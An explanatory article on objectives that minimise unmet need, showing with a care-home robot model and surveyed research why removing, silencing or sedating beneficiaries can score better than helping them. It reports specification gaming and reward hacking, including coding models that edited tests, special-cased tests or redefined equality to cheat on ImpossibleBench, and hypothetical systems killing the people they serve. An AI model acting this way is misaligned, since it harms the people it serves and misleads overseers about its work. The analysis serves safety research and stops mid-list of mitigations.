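# Objectives that minimise unmet need, and why removing the person in need can satisfy them

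## What is an objective of reducing unmet need, and how can it be met without helping anyone?

A deficit objective is the goal of minimising a count of unmet needs, complaints or shortfalls. Many organisations have goals of this kind, such as reducing hunger, shortening a hospital waiting list or receiving fewer complaints. Some now give these goals to software, which searches for actions that lower the count. But the count also falls when a person in need dies, moves away or gives up complaining. A hospital's waiting list, for example, gets one name shorter whether a patient has surgery or dies waiting.

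### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An objective is a goal for a system, written in a form a machine can compute. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people set the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The objective may be a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise. Other fields use objectives too. Control engineers minimise a cost, for example, and economists maximise welfare.

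In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward at each step, and gradually settles on the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking the mug.

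Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, which is easier to measure and usually goes along with it. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from, so researchers trained agents on the game's running score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

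Such behaviour is called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for any behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the outcome its author intended, such as a student copying someone else's homework. In a much-cited machine example, an agent steering a boat in the racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent's average score was 20 percent above that of human players.

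*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) takes a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected value of the true reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most reward functions in practical use fall short of this demanding standard to some degree. The length of a waiting list falls short of it if at least one way of shortening the list leaves patients worse off.

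*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that most published cases were found the way the boat's was, when someone trained or deployed a system and noticed the shortcut afterwards. Researchers have since begun to look for such cases on purpose, and outside games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how language models behave after training, in eight test settings, five of which involve no coding.

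### From needs to a score

*Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists serving human needs as a primary goal of "human-centred" AI, but also treats need as no easier to define than intelligence. The simplest definition in use is that needs are whatever people say they need. *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adopts a fuller one, in which a need is a gap between what people want to accomplish and what they have achieved so far. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) gives a definition that can be used directly in a formula: a person needs a resource if, without it, they have less than the minimum that anyone should have.

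Call that minimum *m* and what person *i* has *x*ᵢ. The person's shortfall is then

*d*ᵢ = max(0, *m* − *x*ᵢ),

which is zero once they have enough. A deficit objective combines these shortfalls across the roster, meaning the people whose needs the metric counts at the time, and the system's task is to make their total, their average or the largest of them as small as it can.

Suppose a robot in a small care home has the task of minimising the unmet needs of four residents, the beneficiaries whom this objective is meant to serve. They need 0, 1, 2 and 5 more hours of help a day than they get, so the total unmet need is 8 hours, the average is 2 and the maximum is 5. Unmet need cannot fall below zero, so a resident who is thriving, a resident who has only just enough and an empty bed all count as zero.

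### The routes to zero

The robot can give the fourth resident the five hours of help she lacks, as the home's managers intended. This reduces the total unmet need from 8 hours to 3.

Total unmet need also falls from 8 to 3 if she leaves the roster. This removal could happen in several ways: she might die, the home might discharge her, the robot might make her stay so unpleasant that her family takes her elsewhere, or a clerk might reclassify her as the district nurse's responsibility. Removal lowers the average to 1, while helping her would lower it to 0.75. But both reduce the total equally, so under an objective that minimises the total, the choice between them depends on the resources each takes and how long she would otherwise go on needing care.

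Another possibility is to keep her in the home and change what she wants. Sedatives or months of mild discouragement might leave her wanting nothing beyond a bed and a window. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that an immensely powerful machine with the goal of satisfying human desires could probably score higher by rewiring people to be content lying on the ground than by building a utopia around the desires they have now. People's current desires are inconsistent, and one person's often conflict with another's, but the rewired desires need not have either problem. Russell worries about a slower process, in which a machine gradually changes people's surroundings until their preferences are easier to satisfy. He points out that culture and propaganda already do something similar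 for those in power. Changing the resident's wants differs from removing or silencing her, because she is still on the roster and honestly reports that she lacks nothing.

Silencing removes the report of a need while the need and the person remain. Suppose the robot scores better the less often a resident presses a call button. It can get a perfect score overnight if the button is just out of reach, or if the resident has learned that nobody comes. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar but harmless household example, in which a cleaning robot that minimises *visible* clutter may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

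The last route is to redefine who or what counts, though the robot may need help from whoever maintains its settings. If the home decides that only permanent residents count, everyone on a short stay is removed from the score, though only on paper. If it decides that loneliness is not a care need, lonely residents stay on the roster but their loneliness goes unrecorded, which is closer to silencing them. Lowering the minimum *m* to whatever the residents already have also hides unmet need, for all of them at once.

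How many of these routes are open depends partly on how the designers defined a need. If needs are whatever people say they need, then disconnecting a resident's call button counts as reducing need. Defining needs as a list of objective goods closes some of these routes. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* follows the philosopher Len Doyal and the political economist Ian Gough, who name two basic needs, physical health and autonomy (the ability to deliberate and make decisions). By that standard, a robot that sedates a resident has created a need. But none of these definitions rules out removing the person, because each treats a need as something a person has and assumes that the person will be there. At most, a death counts briefly as a failure of health, until the person is taken off the roster.

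### How the worry entered AI writing

The argument appears in the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Peter Norvig. Muehlhauser and Helm place the passage on page 1037 of the 2010 edition, and MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints it. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine whose utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, is designed to minimise total human suffering over time. They reason that people will always find some way to suffer, even in paradise, so every further year with people in it adds to the total. The best decision is therefore to end the human race as soon as possible: "no humans, no suffering". The idea predates its use in AI; Muehlhauser and Helm also cite a 1958 paper in which the philosopher R. N. Smart raised it as an objection to a moral theory.

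A goal can have this fault even when it is worded positively, because "everyone is happy" means the same as "no one is less than happy". *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) lists a case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone. "All people are happy" is then true, because in logic any statement about every member of an empty set is true. The paper also lists a slower variant, in which a secret genocide continues until the few people left, who don't know about it, are all flourishing.

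*Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (jefftk, 2017) quotes at length the cancer example from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. A pharmaceutical company gives its algorithms the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". The algorithms produce a compound that does well in early tests and is then used everywhere to prevent cancer. Years later, a molecular clock inside the compound releases a toxin that kills everyone with traces of the drug in their body before they can grow old enough to develop cancer. The algorithms had combined the toxin with a helpful drug so that people would want to take it.

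Russell's best-known example is about the climate, and Wells reports it in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* from a BBC Radio 4 interview given around the time of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A future climate control system has to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration, and calculates that the easiest way is to get rid of all human beings. If its designers forbid killing, it might instead persuade people to have fewer children, so that no one is left a few generations later. The example doesn't quite fit the pattern, since the system measures carbon dioxide rather than anyone's needs, and removes people because they emit it. But they are also the people the restored climate was meant to benefit, and the example shows that banning one form of removal achieves little while others remain available.

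jefftk had collected such examples in order to complain about them. He had never seen one that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", because each invites the reply that nobody would set things up that way, and he had heard that 80,000 Hours might replace the cancer story. The complaint is fair. A drug trial records deaths as well as tumours, and a company that ignored the deaths would have a problem long before the molecular clock went off. What the stories establish is that the arithmetic of the objective permits the outcome. They are no evidence about how often a real system would find its way there.

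### Side effects and reward tampering

Many AI-risk scenarios involve harm to people or things that happen to be in the way. In one that jefftk quotes from Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, a system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease plans to multiply robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly and do great damage to the biosphere. This damage is a side effect, which we can distinguish from removal by asking whether the score would get worse if the harm were undone and everything else stayed the same. Repairing the biosphere would leave the score for the Parkinson's search unchanged, but bringing back the people whom the cancer drug killed would worsen the cancer system's score, because some of them would go on to develop cancer. In the cancer case, the harm falls on the beneficiaries and directly improves the score. A less destructive plan that found the cure equally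 fast would suit the Parkinson's system just as well, whereas the cancer system scores worse for each person it spares who later develops the disease.

Reward tampering is another distinct fault. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* uses the term for direct interference with the mechanism that delivers the reward, and "wireheading" for an agent's modification of its own reward processing. In the care home, the robot would overwrite its stored score with a zero. The residents would be no better off, but they would still be there, and the remedy would be to secure the machine. Securing the machine would not prevent removal, because the sensors already work, the sum is correct, and the unmet needs of the people on the roster really have fallen.

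Silencing is nearer the border, because a call button is part of the system that produces the score. It resembles an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Better observation can help against silencing too, because a night nurse who walks the corridor will find a resident who cannot reach her button, but it does not help against removal, because the resident is no longer there to be found. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking, their other name for specification gaming, into flaws in the reward itself and gaps in the environment that let an agent get round the task. Removal under a deficit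 objective belongs with the flawed rewards, which are usually fixed by changing what the agent is rewarded for.

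## Why can removing the person score better than helping?

Let *R* be the care home's roster on a given day and *d*ᵢ the shortfall of resident *i*. An objective that minimises total unmet need gives that day the score

*S* = −Σ *d*ᵢ, added up over every resident *i* in *R*.

No shortfall is negative, so *S* can never rise above zero. It reaches zero when every resident has enough, but also when *R* is empty, because a sum with no terms is zero. The second case matters because the robot affects who will be on the roster tomorrow. It hands out pills, responds to falls at night and largely decides how pleasant the home is to live in.

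### The value of absence

The formula has no term for people who have left, and this amounts to giving each of them a score of zero. To see this, keep everyone who has ever lived in the home in the sum, and give each absent person a score of *v* per day:

*S* = −Σ *d*ᵢ (over those present) + *v* × (number absent).

Here *v* is the value of absence, and in a plain deficit objective it is zero. Zero is also the best score that anyone present can get, so a dead resident scores as well as one who lacks nothing, and better than one who is an hour short of help. A program that loops over only the current residents sets *v* to zero, even if the designer never chose that value.

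Zero may be the right score for some residents who have left a care home. One who recovers from a broken hip and moves out has no unmet need for the care home to count. The objective is flawed because a resident who died of neglect also scores zero.

Removing a resident improves a day's score exactly when *v* is greater than −*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the shortfall she would have if she stayed. When *v* is zero, removal improves the score whenever care cannot fully meet her need.

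### A care home with ten residents

A robot that plans ahead adds up its scores over many days. Suppose that the home has ten residents and that even the best possible care leaves each of them with one unit of unmet need a day, perhaps because of chronic pain that no treatment fully controls. Reinforcement learning usually gives later costs less weight, by multiplying them by a discount factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a unit of need tomorrow counts as 0.99 of a unit today, and a unit 69 days from now counts as about half. The best possible care then costs

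10 + 9.9 + 9.801 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 discounted units.

If the robot could empty the home this morning, the total unmet need from today onwards would be zero. Suppose the designers anticipated this and added a one-off penalty for emptying the home. Removal would then add only the penalty to the robot's total, while care would add 1,000, so removal remains optimal under any penalty below 1,000. Even a penalty of 500 would be too small to prevent removal, though a designer might well think it prohibitive because it is fifty times the home's daily total.

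In general, with *n* residents, *r* units of unmet need each under the best care and a discount factor γ, the penalty has to exceed *nr* ÷ (1 − γ). When *nr* is 10, the threshold is 10 for a robot that considers only today (γ = 0), 100 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.999. No finite penalty is enough for a robot that does not discount at all and expects to run forever. Removal therefore becomes more attractive as a system gives more weight to the future, which designers often want it to do.

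Better care lowers the threshold. If the robot can reduce each resident's unmet need to a tenth of a unit, the threshold falls to 100. If it can meet every need in full, removing residents gains nothing, so any penalty will deter it. Without a penalty the two options tie, and even a small charge for staff time or electricity would make the empty home score better.

The total is a sum over residents, so the robot can also make the comparison one resident at a time. Each of the ten adds 100 discounted units to the total. Someone with seven units of daily need that care cannot relieve would add 700, and someone whom care can help completely would add nothing, so the people whom care helps least are most at risk. A flat penalty of 300 per person removed would protect everyone with less than three units of such need, but no one with more.

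Attempts at removal can fail, of course. Say that an attempt works with probability *p*, and that otherwise the residents stay and their care continues as before. How much this matters depends on what triggers the penalty:

- If the robot pays for every attempt, the threshold is 1,000*p*, or 500 when the chances are even.
- If it pays only when the removal succeeds, *p* cancels out and the threshold is still 1,000.
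- If it pays only when the removal fails, the threshold is 1,000*p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 9,000 for a robot that succeeds nine times in ten.

A home that learns of mistreatment only from residents' complaints is in roughly the last position, because it hears only from the residents the robot failed to remove.

Removal can score better than helping even when it is slow. Suppose the robot neglects everyone until they leave, and the neglect raises each resident's unmet need from one unit a day to three. If all of them are gone after 30 days, the discounted total is about 781 units, which is still less than the 1,000 under good care. Removal scores worse than good care if it takes more than about 40 days.

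Ordinary turnover weakens the incentive. If each resident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving each day anyway, the threshold drops from 1,000 to about 910. New arrivals weaken the incentive more. Removing a resident gains nothing if someone with the same needs fills the bed at once, and about 26 units instead of 100 if the bed stays empty for 30 days first. If the newcomer needs less, part of the gain is permanent.

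The designers could replace the one-off penalty with a daily penalty for each absent resident, which means setting *v* below zero. With a penalty of one unit a day, removal scores exactly the same as the best care, whatever the discount factor. For a fixed list of people, a reward of one unit a day for each person present has the same effect. Either way, the designers no longer need to know the discount factor, but they do need to know how much need will remain under the best care.

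### Totals, averages and maximums

Not every deficit objective uses a total. Suppose a smaller home has five residents with shortfalls of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7.

| Change | Total | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Meet all the needs of the worst-off resident | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Remove the worst-off resident | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Remove a satisfied resident | 10 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Remove everyone | 0 | undefined | undefined |

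Removing the worst-off resident improves all three measures. As with the four residents in the earlier example, only the average can improve more from helping her than from removing her, and only if care can meet almost all her needs, leaving her with less than 0.75 units of need.

The average does protect people who are doing well, since removing someone lowers it only if that person's shortfall is above the average. When a satisfied resident leaves, for example, it rises to 2.5. But each removal changes the average. Once the resident with a shortfall of 7 has gone, it is 0.75, and the residents with shortfalls of 1 and 2 are both above it. Removing them too brings the average to zero, with two contented people left in the home. The secret genocide in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* follows the same pattern and stops when the few survivors are flourishing.

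In the ten-person home, where everyone lacks one unit, the average and maximum unmet need are both 1 whether ten residents remain or just one. The robot therefore gains nothing on either measure by removing only some of the residents. However, it could halve the average by admitting ten people who need no help.

Combining the measures does not solve the problem. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, traces a family of paradoxes in ethics to the conflict between maximising total wellbeing, maximising average wellbeing and avoiding suffering. He finds that under a fixed exchange rate between these aims, one can easily outweigh another. For instance, a weighting that seems sensible for today's population might make the average irrelevant once the population is much larger. He recommends instead that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's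 lives remain uncertain about which objective is right, and perhaps ask a human when the objectives disagree. This is sensible advice for many dilemmas, but it would not protect the resident with a shortfall of 7. The total, the average and the maximum all improve when she leaves, so a robot unsure which of them to use would find no disagreement that would prompt it to ask a human.

### The average of nobody

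The average shortfall in an empty home is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The code still has to return a result, so whoever writes it decides how an empty home scores.

If the programmer returns zero for an empty home, the empty home gets a perfect score. If the program carries forward the last known average, the robot scores best by emptying the home on the day the average is lowest, because the score then stays at that figure. If the program skips days with no residents, the record omits both those days and the people who were removed. The programmer could also return a very bad score for an empty home, but would have to anticipate the problem.

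Common software handles empty lists in different ways. In the programming language Python, the sum of an empty list is 0, but taking its maximum stops the program with an error. The numerical library NumPy gives the mean of an empty list as "not a number", with a warning. Any "greater than" comparison with that value is false, so if an optimiser doesn't check for it, whether it chooses the empty home can depend on the order in which it compares its options.

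### Would a notion of "enough" prevent this?

Many worries about AI objectives concern systems that pursue more of something without limit, and one proposed remedy is to give them goals they can complete. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) models such goals on homeostasis, the process that keeps the body's temperature, water and other variables within a healthy range. A homeostatic agent has a target for each objective and loses points according to the square of its distance above or below that target. If its task is to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then stops.

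Squaring the distance from a target does curb over-provision. If the target is three meals a day, giving a resident six adds a penalty of (6 − 3)² = 9 points, the same as giving her none, so the robot has no reason to force-feed anyone. But the target doesn't determine how the program scores a resident who has died. If the program deletes her record, her term disappears and she adds no penalty, just like a resident who gets exactly three meals. If it keeps the record and enters zero meals, she adds 9 points a day for as long as the robot runs.

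Squaring the shortfalls can strengthen the incentive to remove the worst-off person. For the five residents above, the squared shortfalls are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 49. Removing the worst-off resident cuts their sum from 54 to 5, a fall of 91 percent, compared with 70 percent for the plain total. Squaring is meant to direct effort to the largest gap, and it does so whether that effort closes the gap or removes the person who has it.

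Pihlakas also wants agents to have many objectives at once, so that they cannot pursue one at the expense of the rest. A robot that balanced food, drink and company would not let a resident go thirsty to feed her better. But removing her involves no trade-off between her needs, because it takes all of them out of the score together. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion about a psychological measure of wellbeing with five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A machine instructed to make all people flourish by that measure could not plausibly succeed by paralysing their faces into smiles or putting electrodes in their brains, but it could still satisfy the instruction by killing everyone.

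The proposal's answer to killing comes from outside the idea of "enough". Pihlakas suggests that "don't kill humans" might be a hard constraint, with extremely high weight or absolute priority. Other safety aims could be soft constraints, with penalties that grow as the square of the violation. Whether a soft constraint prevented the robot from removing residents would depend a good deal on the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty were 50 times the square of the number of residents removed. In the ten-person home, removing everyone would add 5,000 units of penalty and remove only 1,000, so the robot would not do it. Removing one resident would add 50 and remove 100, so the robot would still gain by doing that.

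A target can protect people if it is reachable. If the designers of the ten-person home decide that one unit of unmet need is tolerable, everyone's shortfall is zero under good care and the incentive to remove them disappears, but the objective no longer counts their pain. Pihlakas sees a related difficulty with unreachable targets. An objective with such a target becomes a "negative utility monster", which takes up all the agent's attention because it is always the furthest from being satisfied, and the agent may have to give it up. In a care home, the robot would then stop trying to relieve the need of the resident whom care helps least.

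A commenter on the essay raises a different objection, that an agent that stops at "good enough" could still build a copy of itself that does not. Pihlakas accepts that this might happen and replies that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but was not meant to be sufficient.

### Leaving out something people value

We can also describe removal as the result of an omission. People care that the residents are alive and present as well as that they are comfortable, and a deficit objective covers only their comfort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens to omitted values in a simple model. The state of their world is a list of attributes that people value. The model has four main assumptions:

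- People's utility is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- So does a cost function, which limits what is possible, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises strictly with each of them.

They show that if the world settles into a final state as the robot optimises, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest value in that state. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better, so the state would not be final.

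Something like this happens in the care home if short staffing causes the unmet need. Suppose ten residents each need six hours of help, but the home has only 50 hours to give, so each gets five and the total shortfall is ten hours. Removing one resident eliminates her one-hour shortfall and frees the five hours she was receiving for the others, so the total falls to four. Removing a second brings it to zero, with two hours to spare.

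The theorem resembles the care-home argument but does not prove it, because the analogy fails in two ways. First, the theorem assumes a proxy that always rises when its attributes do, whereas shortfalls stop at zero. Once the remaining eight residents have enough, more staff time cannot improve the score, so the robot has no reason to remove anyone else. Second, no amount of staff time would relieve chronic pain, and removing a person who has it frees nothing useful. Removal improves the score only by deleting that person's term.

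Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is only sometimes disastrous, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which it is. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. If this holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level.

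Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because an attribute may reach its lower limit before the outcome becomes worse overall. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and a robot maximises only happiness. If they start with 2 units of each, they end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better overall. If they start with 3 of each, they end in the same place, which is clearly worse than where they began. The condition is too strong because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler test, Actual Balance, which requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today.

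For the care home, the test is whether an empty home is worse than one with ten residents who each lack a little. Most people would say it is, if the home is empty because the residents died. But this is a value judgement, which is an input to the mathematics.

Adding the missing attribute to the objective may not solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. For example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction may end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. They prove that when the range of possibilities is bounded, any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse scores highest under some proxy that rises with every attribute.

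The empty care home is one of these states. Adding anyone to it adds some unmet need, so a robot that values both having residents and keeping need low may still choose it. If the robot gets more than one unit of reward a day for each resident, it keeps all ten, and if it gets less than one, it keeps none. Cross and colleagues show only that such bad proxies exist. They do not establish how likely training is to produce one.

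### What the argument needs

For removal to be the robot's best plan, it must be available, cheap enough, foreseen and unpenalised.

Availability depends mostly on what the system controls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about. The probability *p* in the care-home calculation is a simple version of this. The chance of emptying the home is close to zero for a program that only drafts the staff rota, but much higher for a system that controls medication or decides on discharges.

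A plan's drawbacks include effort, delay and any harm that raises the unmet-need score before the person is removed, as neglect does. A quick administrative discharge may therefore be a better plan for the robot than violence.

The agent must also learn that removing the person improves its score. Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophes of this kind result from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. Their example of a competent system is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator meant to test its code. To do this, the agent had to know what causes outages. A care robot might not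 need much insight, however. Residents die or move out of any care home, and total unmet need falls each time, so the robot could learn the connection from ordinary records. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting how far an agent departs from its default behaviour can make even a poor proxy useful.

The last requirement is that the objective has no sufficient penalty for removal. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch an objective against a failure once they have identified it, but there are far too many possible failures to list. The theorem behind this claim assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or at most about a cluster of similar ones. Removal by death is easier to guard against, because nearly all the outcomes in which the robot kills the residents are bad for the same reason, and a single large penalty could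 cover them. Departures are harder to penalise correctly, because some of the people who leave a care home have recovered, and a penalty on every departure would give the robot a reason to keep them there.

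## Have trained AI agents done this?

No published experiment appears to show a trained agent removing the people it should be serving because their removal improved a deficit score. But there is good evidence of related behaviour. Some agents have ended their own tasks early to stop losing points, and language models often edit the tests that detect their mistakes. In a few simulations, agents can also harm or expel people or group members, though the agents had other reasons for doing so.

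### An agent that can end its own rewards

The mathematics is simplest when the agent can cause its own death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations, but theorists use it to study how very capable agents might behave.

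The probabilities AIXI assigns to everything it might perceive next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the gap as the chance that the agent dies. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, there is a 10 percent chance that the agent perceives nothing and never acts again. They prove that, under this interpretation, a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. As in the care home's total, death counts as zero because it adds no terms to the sum.

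An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids death whenever some other action has a nonzero value, because that value must be positive. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses death as soon as it can. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works.

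This result is surprising because adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 at each of three steps but can stop after the first.

| Scoring | Continue for three steps | Stop after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Subtract 1 for each step the agent takes | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Subtract 1 for all three steps, even after stopping | −1.2 | −2.4 |

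With the original rewards, continuing is better than stopping. After the subtraction, stopping is better, because an agent that continues loses the extra 1 three times and an agent that stops loses it once. If 1 is also subtracted for each step after stopping, both plans lose 3 in total and continuing is better again. The constant is harmless only if it is also subtracted for the steps when the agent is gone.

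The best possible score on a deficit objective is zero, so its scores always fall in the negative range. The theorem doesn't cover the care home directly, because the robot is still running after a resident dies. It becomes relevant if the robot learns in a simulator that ends each training episode when the simulated patient dies, because the death then also ends the robot's penalties.

Martin and colleagues also show that the longer AIXI survives, the higher the probability it assigns to its environment being safe, even if the environment is dangerous, because it can never observe its own death and learn from it. A care robot, however, could observe other people's deaths and learn from them.

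They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find out how, and so might never become a danger to people. They add that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks, and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be a considerable design problem.

### Imitators that finish early

Something close to this happens in ordinary machine learning. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. In the method they examined, a second program called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. It gives each action a number *D* between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the action looks like the expert's, and a formula turns *D* into the agent's reward. Researchers had used three formulas:

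- −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive.
- log *D*, which is always negative.
- log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which can be either.

With all three formulas, the reward after an episode ended was zero by default. The choice of formula could therefore determine whether the agent preferred to continue or stop, regardless of what the expert had done.

Rewards that are always positive encourage an agent to prolong an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from a start to a midpoint to a goal, where the episode ends. An agent could go from the midpoint back to the start and then repeat the route. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. With their figures and a discount factor of 0.99, the route with the detour scores about 1.06, compared with about 0.77 for the expert's route.

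Always-negative rewards have the opposite effect, and agents trained on them do badly at tasks that require them to keep going. The third formula causes the same problem early in training, when the agent's actions are easy to tell from an expert's and most of its rewards are therefore negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. A walking robot can do this by falling over.

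One of their experiments shows how much the sign of the reward matters by itself. They trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every action. The agent therefore received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. Staying upright was still enough to earn it a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and more than another agent earned by directly copying the expert's recorded actions.

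Their repair stops treating the end of an episode as worth zero. It adds an artificial "absorbing state", which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's demonstrations, as it does for any other state. They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. With always-positive rewards and no repair, the agent failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, but with the repair it quickly learned from demonstrations people had recorded in virtual reality. This test concerned lingering, but Kostrikov and colleagues also found that the third formula needed the repair to prevent early endings.

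In the care home example, the repair means that the robot learns the value of a resident's absence from examples instead of leaving it at zero. This has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the repair turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra software around each environment. It also depends on good examples. A care robot would need records of good carers. Some of their residents also die, and the robot would presumably learn to match that death rate, including any deaths that better care could have prevented.

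These experiments are the best evidence that trained agents respond to an unintended zero. But the agents ended their own episodes, and nobody in the simulation depended on them.

### Emptying the list

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an older case that involves no agent. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

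The sorting case closely resembles removing the person in need, because the test counted errors only among the items present and the program controlled which items were present. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught this. According to the collection, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually solved the problem in every case of this kind it describes. The fix was easy for sorting because the right number of items was known in advance, unlike the right number of residents in a care home.

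### Coding agents that edit the tests

Developers usually check code written by language models by running tests. A failing test is like a complaint in that it reports a fault and makes the score worse. A coding agent can respond by fixing the fault or removing the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug.

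Zhong and colleagues measured how often models do such things by making coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, so any pass counted as cheating. They had a language model alter the tests in two existing problem sets, LiveCodeBench (short programming exercises) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software with many files), so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer was wrong; a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions implied 4, for example. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers to the same question. The agents could read and edit the tests, had instructions not to change them, and could submit up to ten times.

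GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of the cases where they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods. They wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it, counted how often a function had run so that it could return different results for the same input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

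Several simple measures reduced the cheating:

- **Stricter instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same prompt left o3 at 33 percent.
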